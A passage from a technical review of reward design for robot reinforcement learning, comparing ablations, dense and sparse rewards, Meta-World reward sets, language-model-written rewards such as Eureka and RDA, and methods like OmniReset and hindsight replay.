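The fall from 98% to zero overstates the effect of the height factor itself, because the version without it also practised over a much narrower range of distances. Training started with the cube about 5 cm from the scoop and moved it 5 cm farther away whenever success passed 80%. A version that could not load the cube at short range never practised at long range, yet the test placed cubes up to 1.5 m away. Kang and colleagues attribute the low approach rates to this limited practice.

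In the extreme case of a missing early signal, nothing the untrained robot does changes the reward in a useful way. The learning curve then stays flat from the start, as it did for the arms that Chopra and colleagues trained with a sparse reward. A reward that looks dense can have the same problem. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) examines rewards written by language models and found that many of those for lifting an object gave nothing for height until the grasp passed a strict test. The arm could earn points for approaching the object, but if its grip narrowly failed the test, it learned nothing from raising the object.

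Extra reward terms can provide guidance that the basic reward lacks. Shirai and colleagues also taught their robot to tip a box without a wall, a harder task because fewer movements work. They trained the robot three times with each reward. It did not learn the task from the basic reward, either alone or with a term for following the demonstrated positions. It succeeded when they also added terms for matching the direction of the demonstrated contact force and for touching the right surfaces.

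They tested policies trained with two of these rewards on a physical arm, using the easier task with the wall. The box weighed 110 g, but they set the weight given to each policy as input to 50, 110 or 300 g, with three attempts at each value. The policy trained with position guidance alone succeeded twice at 50 g, three times at 110 g and never at 300 g. The policy trained with both position and contact guidance succeeded in all nine attempts. Such hardware evidence about individual reward terms is rare, though this comes from 18 attempts.

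A robot can also learn the first part of a task and stop there. *FlowDPG* (2026) studied a task in which a robot opens a case, handles a pod, closes the case and puts it away. The reward combines a measure of progress within each stage, a bonus for moving to the next stage and a final bonus. Without the bonus for moving to the next stage, the robot covered 76% of the sequence, because finishing a stage gave hardly more reward than hovering near its end. This is a local optimum at a subgoal, where small changes to the behaviour cannot improve it but a larger change would. It appears in a learning curve as a plateau, with the robot succeeding at early stages but not later ones.

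Coverage was 80% without the progress measure. It fell to 60% without either term, lower than before reinforcement learning began. With only the final bonus, the reward did not distinguish a closed case at the start from a closed case at the end, and the robot often skipped the pod and put the case away.

A missing term can also undo skills a robot had begun to learn. *Swooper* (2026) started from a trained flight policy and taught a drone to grasp objects in flight. Without a reward for each phase of the grasp, the drone gradually lost the ability to complete the whole sequence. With the phase reward but no reward for opening and closing the gripper on time, the drone learned basic gripper use but often opened the gripper too late and hit the object.

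### Dense rewards early, sparse rewards late

If a dense reward mainly helps at the start, an engineer could remove it later. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) tested this idea, called Dense2Sparse, in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*. They trained a simulated arm with seven joints using TD3, which reuses old experience as SAC does, and did three runs per reward. The dense reward relied on a network that estimated a block's position from one camera, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. After a set number of episodes, they switched to a reward for completed stages, and the simulator judged correctly whether each stage was complete.

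On the task of lifting the block, average success was 60% with the sparse reward, 65% with the dense reward and 99% with the switch. The sparse reward was less sparse than usual because it also gave points for touching and grasping the block. Luo and colleagues attribute the dense reward's weakness to errors in the estimated position. With an error of 1.4 cm, a gripper exactly at the block's centre can score 0.86 while one beside it scores 1. In another run, which supports this explanation, they kept the dense reward throughout but computed it from the true position, and the arm did as well as with the switch. In this experiment the switch removed a measurement error, and a dense reward without that error did no harm late in training.

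*AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for fading out dense rewards. The researchers trained policies that had already learned from demonstrations and that take camera images and a written instruction as input. The ablation used ten long simulated tasks from the LIBERO-LONG benchmark, with 50 trials per task. They compared a reward for complete success, a reward for each completed subtask and a dense reward for estimated progress. They tested each with PPO and with SAPO, their modification of PPO, which reduces the blame that earlier, successful subtasks receive when a later one fails.

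| Reward | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Complete success only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Each completed subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Dense progress | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Dense progress, faded out | not reported | 89.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that dense rewards speed up early learning but can later dilute the success signal and draw the policy toward local gains. Dilution can happen because PPO usually rescales its estimates of how good each action was to have the same spread in every batch. Suppose success causes a spread of 1 in these estimates and the dense terms add an unrelated spread of 2. The total spread is then √5, or about 2.24, so rescaling shrinks the part due to success from 1 to about 0.45. This does no harm early in training, when almost no attempt succeeds and there is little success signal to dilute.

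The table gives only weak evidence that the dense reward does harm late in training. With SAPO, the dense reward scored 0.4 percentage points below the subtask reward, a difference of two attempts out of 500, and fading it out gained three attempts. With 500 attempts, a success rate near 89% has an uncertainty of about 1.4 points from chance alone. With PPO, the densest reward did best. Changing the algorithm gained between 7.2 and 9.6 points, more than any change of reward.

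The dense reward in AtomicRL is almost potential-based, and its potential is the share of the task completed so far. But Zhang and colleagues set the shaping term to zero on the last step of an episode, a remedy that Grześ found insufficient. An attempt that runs out of time after three of four subtasks keeps the credit for those three, so the proof of policy invariance doesn't apply. Fading the shaping term to zero also removes this leftover credit.

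*Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) gives a clearer sign of a conflict between dense reward and success. It trained a simulated arm to lift a cube, with ten runs per setting. PPO reached a success rate of 0.73 with a sparse reward and 0.81 with a dense one, although the dense runs had half as many steps. ASPO, which changes how PPO limits its updates, reached 0.07 with the sparse reward and 0.28 with the dense one. In the dense runs with ASPO, success rose at first and then fell while the return stayed relatively high, so a learning curve that showed only the return would have hidden the decline.

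*WoVR* (2026) trained robot policies inside a learned simulator and changed only the reward model. The version with a dense reward improved faster at first, but both versions ended at similar success rates. Collecting attempts with the dense version took about three times as long because its reward model was larger, so needing fewer training steps early on may not have saved any time. Changing the reward during training had a larger effect in *UniBYD* (2025), which studied learning from human demonstrations. Its reward gradually moves the robot from imitation toward its own exploration, and without this change, success on one task fell from 93.0% to 75.4%.

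Reward Training Wheels, by Wang and colleagues, uses a second learning program, called the teacher, to set the timing of auxiliary rewards. The teacher observes how well a robot is doing and adjusts the weights of these rewards between 0 and 1, while the reward for reaching the goal stays fixed. The robots were wheeled vehicles, so the results are not evidence about arms. On rough terrain in simulation, the vehicle succeeded in 76.7% of trials with the teacher, 34.4% with fixed weights from an expert and 12.2% with random weights. In a second task, driving through narrow spaces, the gap was much smaller, with 82.7% for the teacher and 80.3% for the expert's weights. A small physical vehicle crossed a course of rocks in 5 of 5 trials with the teacher and 2 of 5 with the expert's weights.

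On rough terrain, the auxiliary rewards did not fade away, although the name suggests they should. The weight on progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, and the weight on the penalty for tilting rose from 0.47 to 0.55 before falling to 0.42. The weight on speed rose from 0.52 to 0.65, and the weight on the penalty for stalling rose from 0.53 to 0.65. The sum of the four weights rose from 1.97 to 2.04. Wang and colleagues did not train a vehicle with the teacher's final weights held fixed, so the gain may have come from better weights rather than from changing them over time.

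### What ablations cannot show

An ablation usually removes a term from a reward that was tuned with the term in place. Kang and colleagues chose the values 30, 4 and 100 by experiment for the full reward. Without the bonus of 100, a steeper distance factor might have kept the throws low and accurate, but they did not report retuning the reduced reward. The drop in success therefore measures only how much removing the term hurts one particular design. The best reward without the term might do much better than the ablated one.

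These experiments often use few training runs. Luo and colleagues used three per setting, and with the plain sparse and dense rewards, results varied widely from run to run. If a reward works in half of all runs, there is a one-in-eight chance that three runs will all succeed and the same chance that they will all fail. Shirai and colleagues tested each version of the pivoting reward in 50 episodes, but the spread they report is between episodes with the same trained policy, so it does not show whether a second training run would give similar results.

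The result of an ablation also depends on the learning algorithm. When ASPO replaced PPO, the success rate for lifting a cube with the same dense reward fell from 0.81 to 0.28. This drop was much larger than the difference between sparse and dense rewards under PPO.

Published ablations probably make the average reward term look more important than it is, and more runs would not remove this bias. Researchers mostly ablate the terms they kept, which are the ones that seemed to help, and they rarely describe the terms they dropped or the designs that failed. The sweeps in which most weights made little difference partly correct for this.

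## Whole reward functions compared on the same tasks

Researchers can also swap one complete reward function for another while keeping the robot, task and training algorithm the same. This resembles the choice an engineer faces more closely than an ablation does, and it has produced some of the largest differences reported. All the experiments described here ran in simulation.

### A benchmark that changed its rewards

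Meta-World is a collection of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as closing a drawer or picking up an object and placing it. Researchers use it to compare algorithms that train a single policy on many tasks at once. A new set of reward functions later replaced the originals, and researchers unknowingly compared results across the two sets in subsequent papers. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) restored both sets and retrained the algorithms on each.

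The developers built the first set, called V1, by removing or changing steps in a single pick-and-place reward to suit the other tasks. This reward guides the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, lower the gripper, close it, rise clear of any wall, move above the goal and come down. The reward depends on whether the gripper has closed before, so the same position can receive different rewards at different times. On the pick-and-place task, the reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success. For some tasks, maximizing a V1 reward never produced a policy with a high success rate.

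The second set, V2, has a mostly separate reward for each task, with values between 0 and 10. It turns each condition, such as the gripper being near the object, into a number that reaches 1 when the arm meets the condition. Two conditions a and b that must both hold are combined as

ab / (a + b − ab)

If a and b are both 0.5, the result is 0.33. If a is 1, the result is b, so a condition that the arm already meets no longer affects the reward. The developers could add conditions to a task's reward until PPO learned the task well enough. In the end, PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks within 20 million steps.

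McLean and colleagues trained five multi-task methods with ten runs per setting, and all five did better with V2. The table shows success rates in percent for three of them, which differ in how they share parts of a neural network between tasks. The published figures come from a 2024 paper that introduced MOORE and compared it with the other two.

| Method | 10 tasks, V1 | 10 tasks, V2 | 10 tasks, published | 50 tasks, V1 | 50 tasks, V2 | 50 tasks, published |
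|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 88.7 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 72.9 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 85.4 | 18.6 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 61.0 |

In the published comparison on ten tasks, MOORE beat Soft Modularization by 16.9 percentage points, but MOORE's result used the V2 rewards and Soft Modularization's used V1. Soft Modularization leads by 1.7 points when both methods use V2 and by 10 when both use V1. PaCo's published lead over Soft Modularization also reverses when both use the same rewards, whether V1 or V2. The apparent gains from better algorithms were largely due to the change in rewards.

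The evidence on 50 tasks is weaker. The table shows MOORE and Soft Modularization about level under V2, with MOORE at 65.3%, but a second table in the same paper gives MOORE 72.0%, which would put it back in the lead by about 6 points. The two tables also give different published scores for PaCo on ten tasks, 85.4 and 71.6. A fifth method, PCGrad, reached 70.5% on ten tasks, while its own paper reported 90%, probably because that paper used a version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

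Part of the difference between V1 and V2 probably comes from the size of their rewards. Multiplying a reward by a constant does not change which policy is best, but it does change training when one network has to estimate the returns for many tasks. The network learns by reducing its squared error, so tasks with large rewards dominate the updates. A 10% error gives a squared error of 14,400 on a reward of 1,200, but only 1 on a reward of 10. McLean and colleagues found that the network's error was much lower with V2, which fits this explanation. However, they did not rescale V1 while keeping its shape, so the experiment does not separate the effect of scale from that of the new conditions.

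The effect of the reward function also depended on the learning algorithm. McLean and colleagues tested two methods that train on some tasks so that they can learn new ones quickly. MAML did about equally well with V1 and V2, but RL² did much worse with V1, probably because its policy takes the raw reward as an input. Each method's settings came from its original paper, which may also have affected the results. PaCo's settings suited V2, which could explain some of its drop to 26.2% under V1. Soft Modularization, however, did better with V2 even though its settings were chosen for V1.

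### Reward code written by a language model

The Meta-World developers improved their rewards by hand, changing the code, training a policy and checking the result. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated this cycle with a language model, GPT-4. Their system, also called Eureka, repeats five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that computes the observations, but not the human-written reward.
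2. It writes 16 reward functions as Python code. Each returns the total reward and the value of every term.
3. The system trains a policy with PPO on each reward function and scores the policy with the task metric, for example whether an object ends up within 3 cm of its target.
4. It keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest and lists how the success rate and the value of each term changed during training.
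5. GPT-4 reads these statistics and writes 16 revised versions.

Under the instructions for the last step, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero. If a term hardly changes during training, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. It should also bring terms that are much larger than the rest into a suitable range. Each search lasts five rounds, with 16 reward functions per round, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so they tried 400 reward functions for each task.

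Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's best rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Nine of the 29 tasks involved various machines, including a walking robot, a drone and an arm that opens a cabinet. The other 20 involved a pair of simulated five-fingered hands. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The detailed results show that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks in the first group and on 15 of the 20 hand tasks. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported 83% appears to count ties as wins.

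GPT-4's first reward functions were on average worse than the human ones, and the system surpassed them only after several revisions. Two rounds of 16 reward functions gave better results than a single round of 32, so the feedback between rounds helped beyond the number of attempts. When that feedback included only the task metric and not the values of the individual reward terms, the average score on the first nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

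On a selection of hand tasks, starting the search from the human reward gave better results than using that reward unchanged or running the usual search. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter, such as the distance from a finger to a handle, but are less good at combining them into a reward.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *RF-Agent* that the advantage depends heavily on the language model and the task. They reran Eureka on seven of the first nine tasks, with 80 reward functions per task, and scored the results on a scale where the human reward is 1 and training directly on the task metric is 0. Eureka averaged 0.63 with the small model GPT-4o-mini and 2.00 with the larger GPT-4o.

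The average of 2.00 is high largely because of the cabinet task, where the task metric was 0.04 without a shaped reward, 0.11 with the human reward and 0.52 with Eureka's, giving a normalized score of 6.9. The other six tasks average about 1.2, and the median of all seven is 1.04. GPT-4o's rewards were therefore about as good as the human ones on a typical task and far better on the cabinet task, where the human reward hardly worked.

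Gao and colleagues also tested ten two-handed tasks, with GPT-4o-mini writing up to 512 reward functions per task. On placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks, for which people had already found good rewards, Eureka reached less than half the success rate of the human rewards. RF-Agent, the team's own system, searches the history of earlier attempts more systematically. With the same small model, it matched or slightly exceeded the human rewards on these three tasks.

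Eureka also needs a person to define good performance by supplying the task metric, as *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out. Ma and colleagues show why this matters with a simulated humanoid whose running was measured by speed. They trained one policy with Eureka's best reward and another with a reward that GPT-4 revised after a person described what was wrong with the gait. The first scored 7.53 for speed and the second 5.58, but 15 of 20 people who watched videos of both preferred the slower, steadier runner.

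### Adding video to the feedback

Two policies can have the same success rate and similar reward statistics but move the robot very differently. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the language model images of the robot. Their system uses GPT-5 to split a written instruction into subtasks and to write reward functions with a term for each subtask. It trains a policy on each reward, records three attempts, and sends GPT-5 a series of images from them along with the reward values. GPT-5 marks each subtask as failed, partly done or done, and explains why. The system keeps the reward with the best average mark, and GPT-5 then rewrites any unclear subtask and revises the reward to correct the failures it described.

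Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, with the human-written dense rewards and with a sparse reward. They used 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four tasks in which a humanoid robot pushes an object, delivers a package, opens a door or plays basketball. Eureka also used GPT-5 here, and every method trained its policies with SAC. RDA and Eureka each ran for five rounds, with four reward functions per round on the tabletop tasks and eight on the humanoid tasks.

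The comparison uses two measures, both between 0 and 1. Success is the share of attempts that pass the benchmark's own test. For alignment, another language model, GPT-4.1, rates how well a video of the robot matches the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Human-written dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
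| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the human-written rewards on the humanoid tasks, but the per-task scores average to the lower figures in the table.

The differences between the rewards varied by task, which the averages don't show. On six of the 12 tabletop tasks, including pushing and picking up a cube, training with any of the three dense rewards led to a success rate of at least 93%. The success rates on the other six were as follows:

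| Tabletop task | Human-written dense | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Pull a cube with a tool | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Roll a ball | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Insert a peg | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Plug in a charger | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Almost all of Eureka's lead over the human rewards comes from two tasks, inserting a peg and rolling a ball. RDA's lead of 0.03 over Eureka is too small to mean much. Lee and colleagues used three random seeds per task, so a score of 0.67 probably means that two runs learned the task and one did not. The success or failure of a single run changes the average over the 12 tasks by about 0.03, which is as much as RDA's lead.

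The hovering problem occurred in one recorded attempt at the charger task. The arm gripped the charger, carried it to the socket, lined it up and stayed there until the episode ended. The rewards for position and angle had nearly stopped rising by then, and only the success bonus distinguished a plugged-in charger from one held in front of the socket. GPT-5 identified this from the images and the reward values. A revised reward included a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre, and RDA was the only method that learned the task.

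### A box delivered the wrong way

In the package task, the humanoid has to walk to a box, place both hands on the back of it and push it smoothly to a goal about two metres away while keeping its balance. In the simulator's code, which Lee and colleagues reproduce, the box measures 80 cm on each side and weighs about 2.6 kg. The success test checks only whether the box is within 10 cm of the goal horizontally. It does not check the box's height or speed, or the robot's hands or posture. The episode ends as soon as the box passes the test.

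GPT-5's first reward had separate terms for standing upright, getting behind the box, touching it with both hands and moving it forward, but neither the reward for bringing the box closer to the goal nor the success bonus depended on the hands. In an early attempt, the robot crouched and pushed the box by leaning its upper body against it, with its hands touching the box only weakly. The box stopped close to the goal and stayed there until the episode ended, without passing the test.

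The printed reward also favors stopping short of the goal, as in the earlier hovering examples. The success bonus is 8, while a robot that earned 0.5 per step by holding the box just outside the goal could collect about 25 at the discount factor of 0.98 used here. The crouching robot may not have stopped for this reason, but even a better policy would not have earned more by finishing.

After the second round of revisions, the robot delivered the box in every test attempt (a success rate of 1.0), but alignment was only 0.30 at first because the robot still pushed with its torso. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have seen no reason to keep revising.

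GPT-5 used the images to make two changes. It rewrote the subtask to require both palms on the back of the box throughout the push. It also multiplied the rewards for moving the box forward and for nearing the goal by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0, the average is 0.4 but the lower score is 0, so a push with one hand or with the torso no longer earns these rewards. Alignment rose to 0.68 by the fourth round, while success stayed high.

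Eureka's policy delivered the box in 95% of attempts by throwing it, and its alignment score was 0.29. Eureka had received the same instruction, but its feedback included only the success rate and the statistics of the reward terms, which did not show that the robot was throwing the box. With the human-written reward, the robot reached the box but never delivered it.

The same gap appeared on a much simpler task, in which the arm had to lift a peg and stand it upright. Eureka's policies succeeded every time but scored 0.46 for alignment, compared with 1.00 for RDA's.

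### How fair the comparisons are

The automated systems choose among many reward functions, while the human reward is a single fixed design. If each attempt at writing a reward has a 10% chance of working, at least one of 20 independent attempts will work 88% of the time, without any improvement in the writing. Lee and colleagues varied the number of reward functions per round in RDA and measured its success rate on the charger and package tasks combined. The rate was 0.20 with one reward function, 0.51 with two, 0.90 with four and 1.00 with eight.

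The size of the search varies widely between studies, even when they use the same name for the method. A claim that a language model writes better rewards than people therefore means little without the number of attempts. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a version of Eureka with the newer model GPT-6 Astra but only two rounds of two reward functions. *MLREF* (2026), another system for writing rewards, runs three complete searches and returns the reward from the best one.

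Both the number of attempts and the type of feedback mattered. In another test on the charger and package tasks, adding the analysis of recorded attempts to a version of Eureka raised success from 0.55 to 0.83 and alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

Choosing the best of many results also favours lucky training runs. Ma and colleagues reduced this problem by training five new policies with each final reward. They then averaged the highest score from each run's saved checkpoints, which numbered ten according to the later version of *Eureka* (2023). This inflates every method's score, but they scored the human rewards in the same way. RDA saves the best reward together with the policy it produced, so its scores may include more luck. It can also continue training from the previous round's best policy, giving the final policy extra training. Adding that feature alone to Eureka raised success only from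 0.50 to 0.55, so the extra training probably explains little of the difference.

A human reward may also do badly because its designer tuned it for a different algorithm, which studies of expert designers have examined directly. RDA and Eureka tested every candidate with the same version of SAC that produced the final scores, but the benchmark's designers could not adjust their rewards to it. The humanoid policies also trained for only 10 million steps because the simulator was slow, and the human rewards might need more. The original Eureka experiments instead favored the human rewards, because Ma and colleagues used PPO settings that others had tuned to make those rewards work well. Eureka's rewards still matched or beat them on most tasks.

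The alignment scores need more caution than the success rates. GPT-4.1 rated each video from 1 to 5, and Lee and colleagues write that they divided the average by 5. The lowest possible score would then be 0.20, yet they report scores as low as 0. They may instead have subtracted 1 from the average rating and divided by 4, in which case the early package score of 0.30 corresponds to an average rating of 2.2.

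The basketball task raises more serious doubts about the judge, GPT-4.1. RDA's policies received a perfect alignment score of 1.00 there although they never made a basket, and GPT-4.1 was instructed to give the top rating only when the robot achieves every goal in the video. Lee and colleagues themselves observed that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it. Without basketball, RDA's average alignment on the humanoid tasks falls from 0.70 to 0.60, compared with 0.46 for Eureka.

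RDA also selects rewards using GPT-5's assessment of the images, and a model from the same company then judges the result. Eureka's feedback is mainly about task success. On the humanoid tasks, each system did better on the measure closest to its own feedback. In the package case, though, the reward values support the rating, because they also show weak contact between the hands and the box.

None of these objections fully accounts for the largest differences in success, which the benchmark's own code measures. On peg insertion, the same arm, trained with the same algorithm and the same number of steps per run, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the human reward and 99% with Eureka's. Luck and tuning for SAC may account for part of that gap, but tuning a reward to an algorithm is a form of reward design. Choosing among 20 rewards would not have helped much if the reward had little influence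 on what the arm learned. It did not help on half of the tabletop tasks, because the human rewards already worked.

The results do not show that language models design rewards better than people. People wrote the second set of Meta-World rewards, and they too revised their code until PPO learned the tasks. Those rewards worked on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. A fairer comparison would give an engineer the same 20 training runs per task that the automated systems had. It would also test whether other changes, such as the more varied starting positions used in OmniReset, could make the original reward work.

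## Experiments in which reward tuning mattered less

Some researchers have kept the reward simple and changed how the robot experiences success during training. They start attempts partway through the task, relabel failed attempts, or have people demonstrate the task and correct the robot's mistakes. Several systems trained in these ways learned difficult assembly tasks with one fixed reward, or with only a signal for success.

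### One reward for six tasks

OmniReset is a training method that Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) presented in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated arm with PPO on six tasks, including inserting a peg, screwing a leg into a table and fitting a drawer into its box. For each task, the engineer specifies which object to move, where it should end up and where the arm may go. A program then generates starting states of four kinds:

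- **Reaching:** the object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is at a random place in the workspace.
- **Near object:** the object lies on the table and the gripper is close to a possible grasp, either open or closed.
- **Grasped:** the gripper holds the object at a random point in the air.
- **Near goal:** the object is at or close to its goal, with the gripper touching it or nearly so.

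The program computes 1,000 possible grasps for the object in advance. It creates the near-goal states by placing the object at the goal and dislodging it with small random forces, which leaves a peg partly inserted at many depths and angles. It discards physically impossible states, and each training episode starts from one of the remaining states, chosen at random.

These starting states make early success far more likely. In the earlier estimate, an untrained arm placed a cube by chance once in a million episodes. If a quarter of episodes start with the cube in the gripper, the arm has only the last step left in those episodes, which it completes by chance one time in 100. It then succeeds in about one in 400 episodes overall.

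Learning then spreads backward from the goal. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to estimate the return from each state. After a few successes, its estimates are high for states near the goal. An action that brings a grasped object into such a state now counts as better than expected, even if the episode ends without success. As the arm learns this step, the estimates rise for grasped states too, and then for states before the grasp. The estimates guide learning much as a potential does in potential-based shaping, except that the network learns them, so no engineer has to write them.

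All six tasks use the same reward with the same weights:

r = 1·success + 0.1·reach + 0.1·distance − penalties

The success term is 1 while the object's position and orientation are both close enough to the goal. The reach term rises as the gripper nears the object, and the distance term rises as the object nears its goal pose. There are small penalties for large actions, abrupt changes and fast joint movement, and a penalty of 100 for unsafe or physically invalid states. Ignoring penalties, holding the object just short of the goal earns at most 0.2 per step, while holding it at the goal earns up to 1.2. Stopping just short is therefore clearly worse than reaching the goal if the episode continues after success.

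Yin and colleagues' reward contains two shaping terms, although they advertise the method on the project's website as needing no reward shaping. Their appendix describes the distance term as a "dense shaping signal". They eliminated only the tuning of these terms for each task.

The OmniReset paper compared its method with three others that learn partly from demonstrations, giving each 100 demonstrations recorded from the finished OmniReset policy. The first added imitation to PPO and always started from reaching states. The second started at random points along a demonstration and rewarded the arm for following it. The third also started from states in the demonstrations, but chose them according to how often the arm succeeded.

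Each task had a hard version, in which the object could start anywhere in a 40 by 30 cm area and the goal varied, and an easy version with a 2 by 2 cm area and a fixed goal. OmniReset reached high success rates on all the tasks, while the other methods made some progress on the easy versions and performed poorly on the hard ones. On the leg task, the other methods had moderate success when the leg started near its hole but made little progress on the full task.

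The same reward led to different strategies. The arm flipped the drawer over and pushed it into the box without grasping it. It picked up the table leg, pressed it against the table to adjust its grip, and then screwed it in.

### What supports the claim about weights

Yin and colleagues write that performance is "largely insensitive to moderate changes in these weights" and that learning depends mainly on how well the starting states cover the task. They report no experiment that changed a weight or removed a reward term. Their two ablations, both on the leg task, varied the number of simulated copies and the range of grasps in the starting states. With fewer copies, the arm learned to finish from near-goal states but not to do the whole task. With a narrower range of grasps, it learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate.

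The claim about starting states has better support, because a method that used OmniReset's reward plus a bonus for following a demonstration still struggled on the hard tasks. OmniReset's reward is therefore not enough without varied starting states. It is unknown whether varied starting states would be enough without the reward's distance terms. Training with the success term alone, from both narrow and wide sets of starting states, would answer this.

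The same reward worked for six tasks, which is also evidence against the need to tune weights for each task. However, all six tasks require moving one rigid object to a given pose, and the distance term directly measures progress toward that pose. A task such as folding a shirt has no single target pose from which to measure distance.

Starting partway through a task is not enough by itself, since Chopra and colleagues also did this and their arm completed no task. However, their training was very short compared with OmniReset's. Their three million steps would amount to about 47 steps for each of the more than 64,000 simulated copies that OmniReset ran at once. Training OmniReset from scratch on four graphics processors took 8 hours for the peg, 16 for the leg and 24 for the drawer.

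The timing of environment resets, rather than the reward, can make a learning curve unstable. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* found that resetting all the parallel environments at the same moment can destabilize PPO when each update uses only a short stretch of experience. Starting the environments at different points in the task gives each update a more even mix of states.

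Results on the physical robot were much weaker than in simulation. The trained policy needs exact object positions, so Yin and colleagues trained a second network to imitate it using camera images. This network, trained on 10,000 simulated attempts with no practice on the physical arm, inserted the peg in 25% of trials. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded in 4%. Camera-based policies succeeded only about half the time even in simulation, so a good part of the loss came from the imitation step.

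### Hindsight experience replay

In the manipulation experiments in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a sparse reward beat several distance rewards. The paper introduced a way to learn from failed attempts by treating what the robot actually did as if it had been the goal.

Suppose an arm has to push a box 30 cm, but the box stops after 18 cm. The reward is −1 at every step until the box reaches the goal, and 0 once it does. The failed attempt earns −1 at every step, so the reward doesn't distinguish it from other failures. Hindsight replay stores a second copy of the attempt with the goal changed to 18 cm. The last step of this copy earns 0, which makes it a successful example of pushing a box 18 cm. Because the policy receives the goal as an input, what it learns about 18 cm can help it reach 20 cm and later 30 cm. The method requires an algorithm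 that learns from stored experience, such as SAC, so it doesn't work with PPO.

A puzzle with no robot shows how much hindsight replay can help. The learner sees a row of bits and flips one at a time to match a target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so random flipping almost never finds the target. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with hindsight replay.

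Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated arm with seven joints to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box, with five runs per setting. The arm learned none of these tasks with the sparse reward alone, but learned all three almost perfectly when hindsight replay was added. The researchers also tried rewards based on the object's distance from the goal or on the change in that distance, but the arm learned no task with any of them, with or without hindsight replay.

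"Hindsight Experience Replay" suggests that a distance reward discourages exploration by penalizing clumsy contact. Suppose the box is 20 cm from its target, and an untrained arm is equally likely to knock it 10 cm closer or 10 cm farther away. If the penalty is the squared distance in metres, it is 0.04 per step when the arm leaves the box alone. After a knock, it is either 0.01 or 0.09, an average of 0.05, so the arm does better on average by not touching the box. With the sparse reward, a bad knock adds no penalty because the reward for that step is −1 either way. In some of the paper's runs with distance rewards, the arm did learn to leave the box alone.

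Their other explanation is that the distance reward differs from the success test, which checks only whether the object ends up within a set radius of the goal.

The distance rewards in this experiment were simple, so it does not show that sparse rewards are better than dense ones in general. Adding a term for moving the gripper toward the object did not make the distance rewards work, but Andrychowicz and colleagues note that successful dense rewards for difficult manipulation tasks were usually more complicated. Simulated arms have since learned many tasks from the staged rewards in ManiSkill and the second version of Meta-World, while plain sparse rewards often fail on ManiSkill.

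Hindsight replay also needed help with picking up the box. Half of the training episodes for that task started with the box already in the gripper, much like OmniReset's grasped states. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train the task without this at first, but later found that placing some of the goals on the table was enough. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) removed the grasped starting state, and hindsight replay alone then always failed. If the arm never lifts the box, every substituted goal is on the table, and the stored attempts contain no example of lifting. Adding human demonstrations solved the task.

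On a physical robot, the policy for picking up the box succeeded in two of five trials at first and in all five after retraining with random errors of about 1 cm in the observations. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) soon used hindsight replay with the same kind of reward, partly because shaped rewards can bias a policy toward worse behaviour. Later systems for physical robots have relied more on demonstrations and human corrections.

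### Success signals on physical robots

A physical robot can learn from a success signal within hours if a person helps it explore. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained one or two robot arms on tasks such as assembling computer parts, fitting a timing belt and flipping an object in a pan. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns on the hardware from camera images.

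The reward comes from a classifier, a network trained to judge from images whether the task is complete. For each task, a person steers the robot through successful and unsuccessful situations to collect about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which takes roughly five minutes. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on test images, but it can mistakenly reward a failed attempt. The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations and supervises training, taking over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck or heads toward failure. The algorithm learns from the demonstrations, the corrections and the robot's own attempts.

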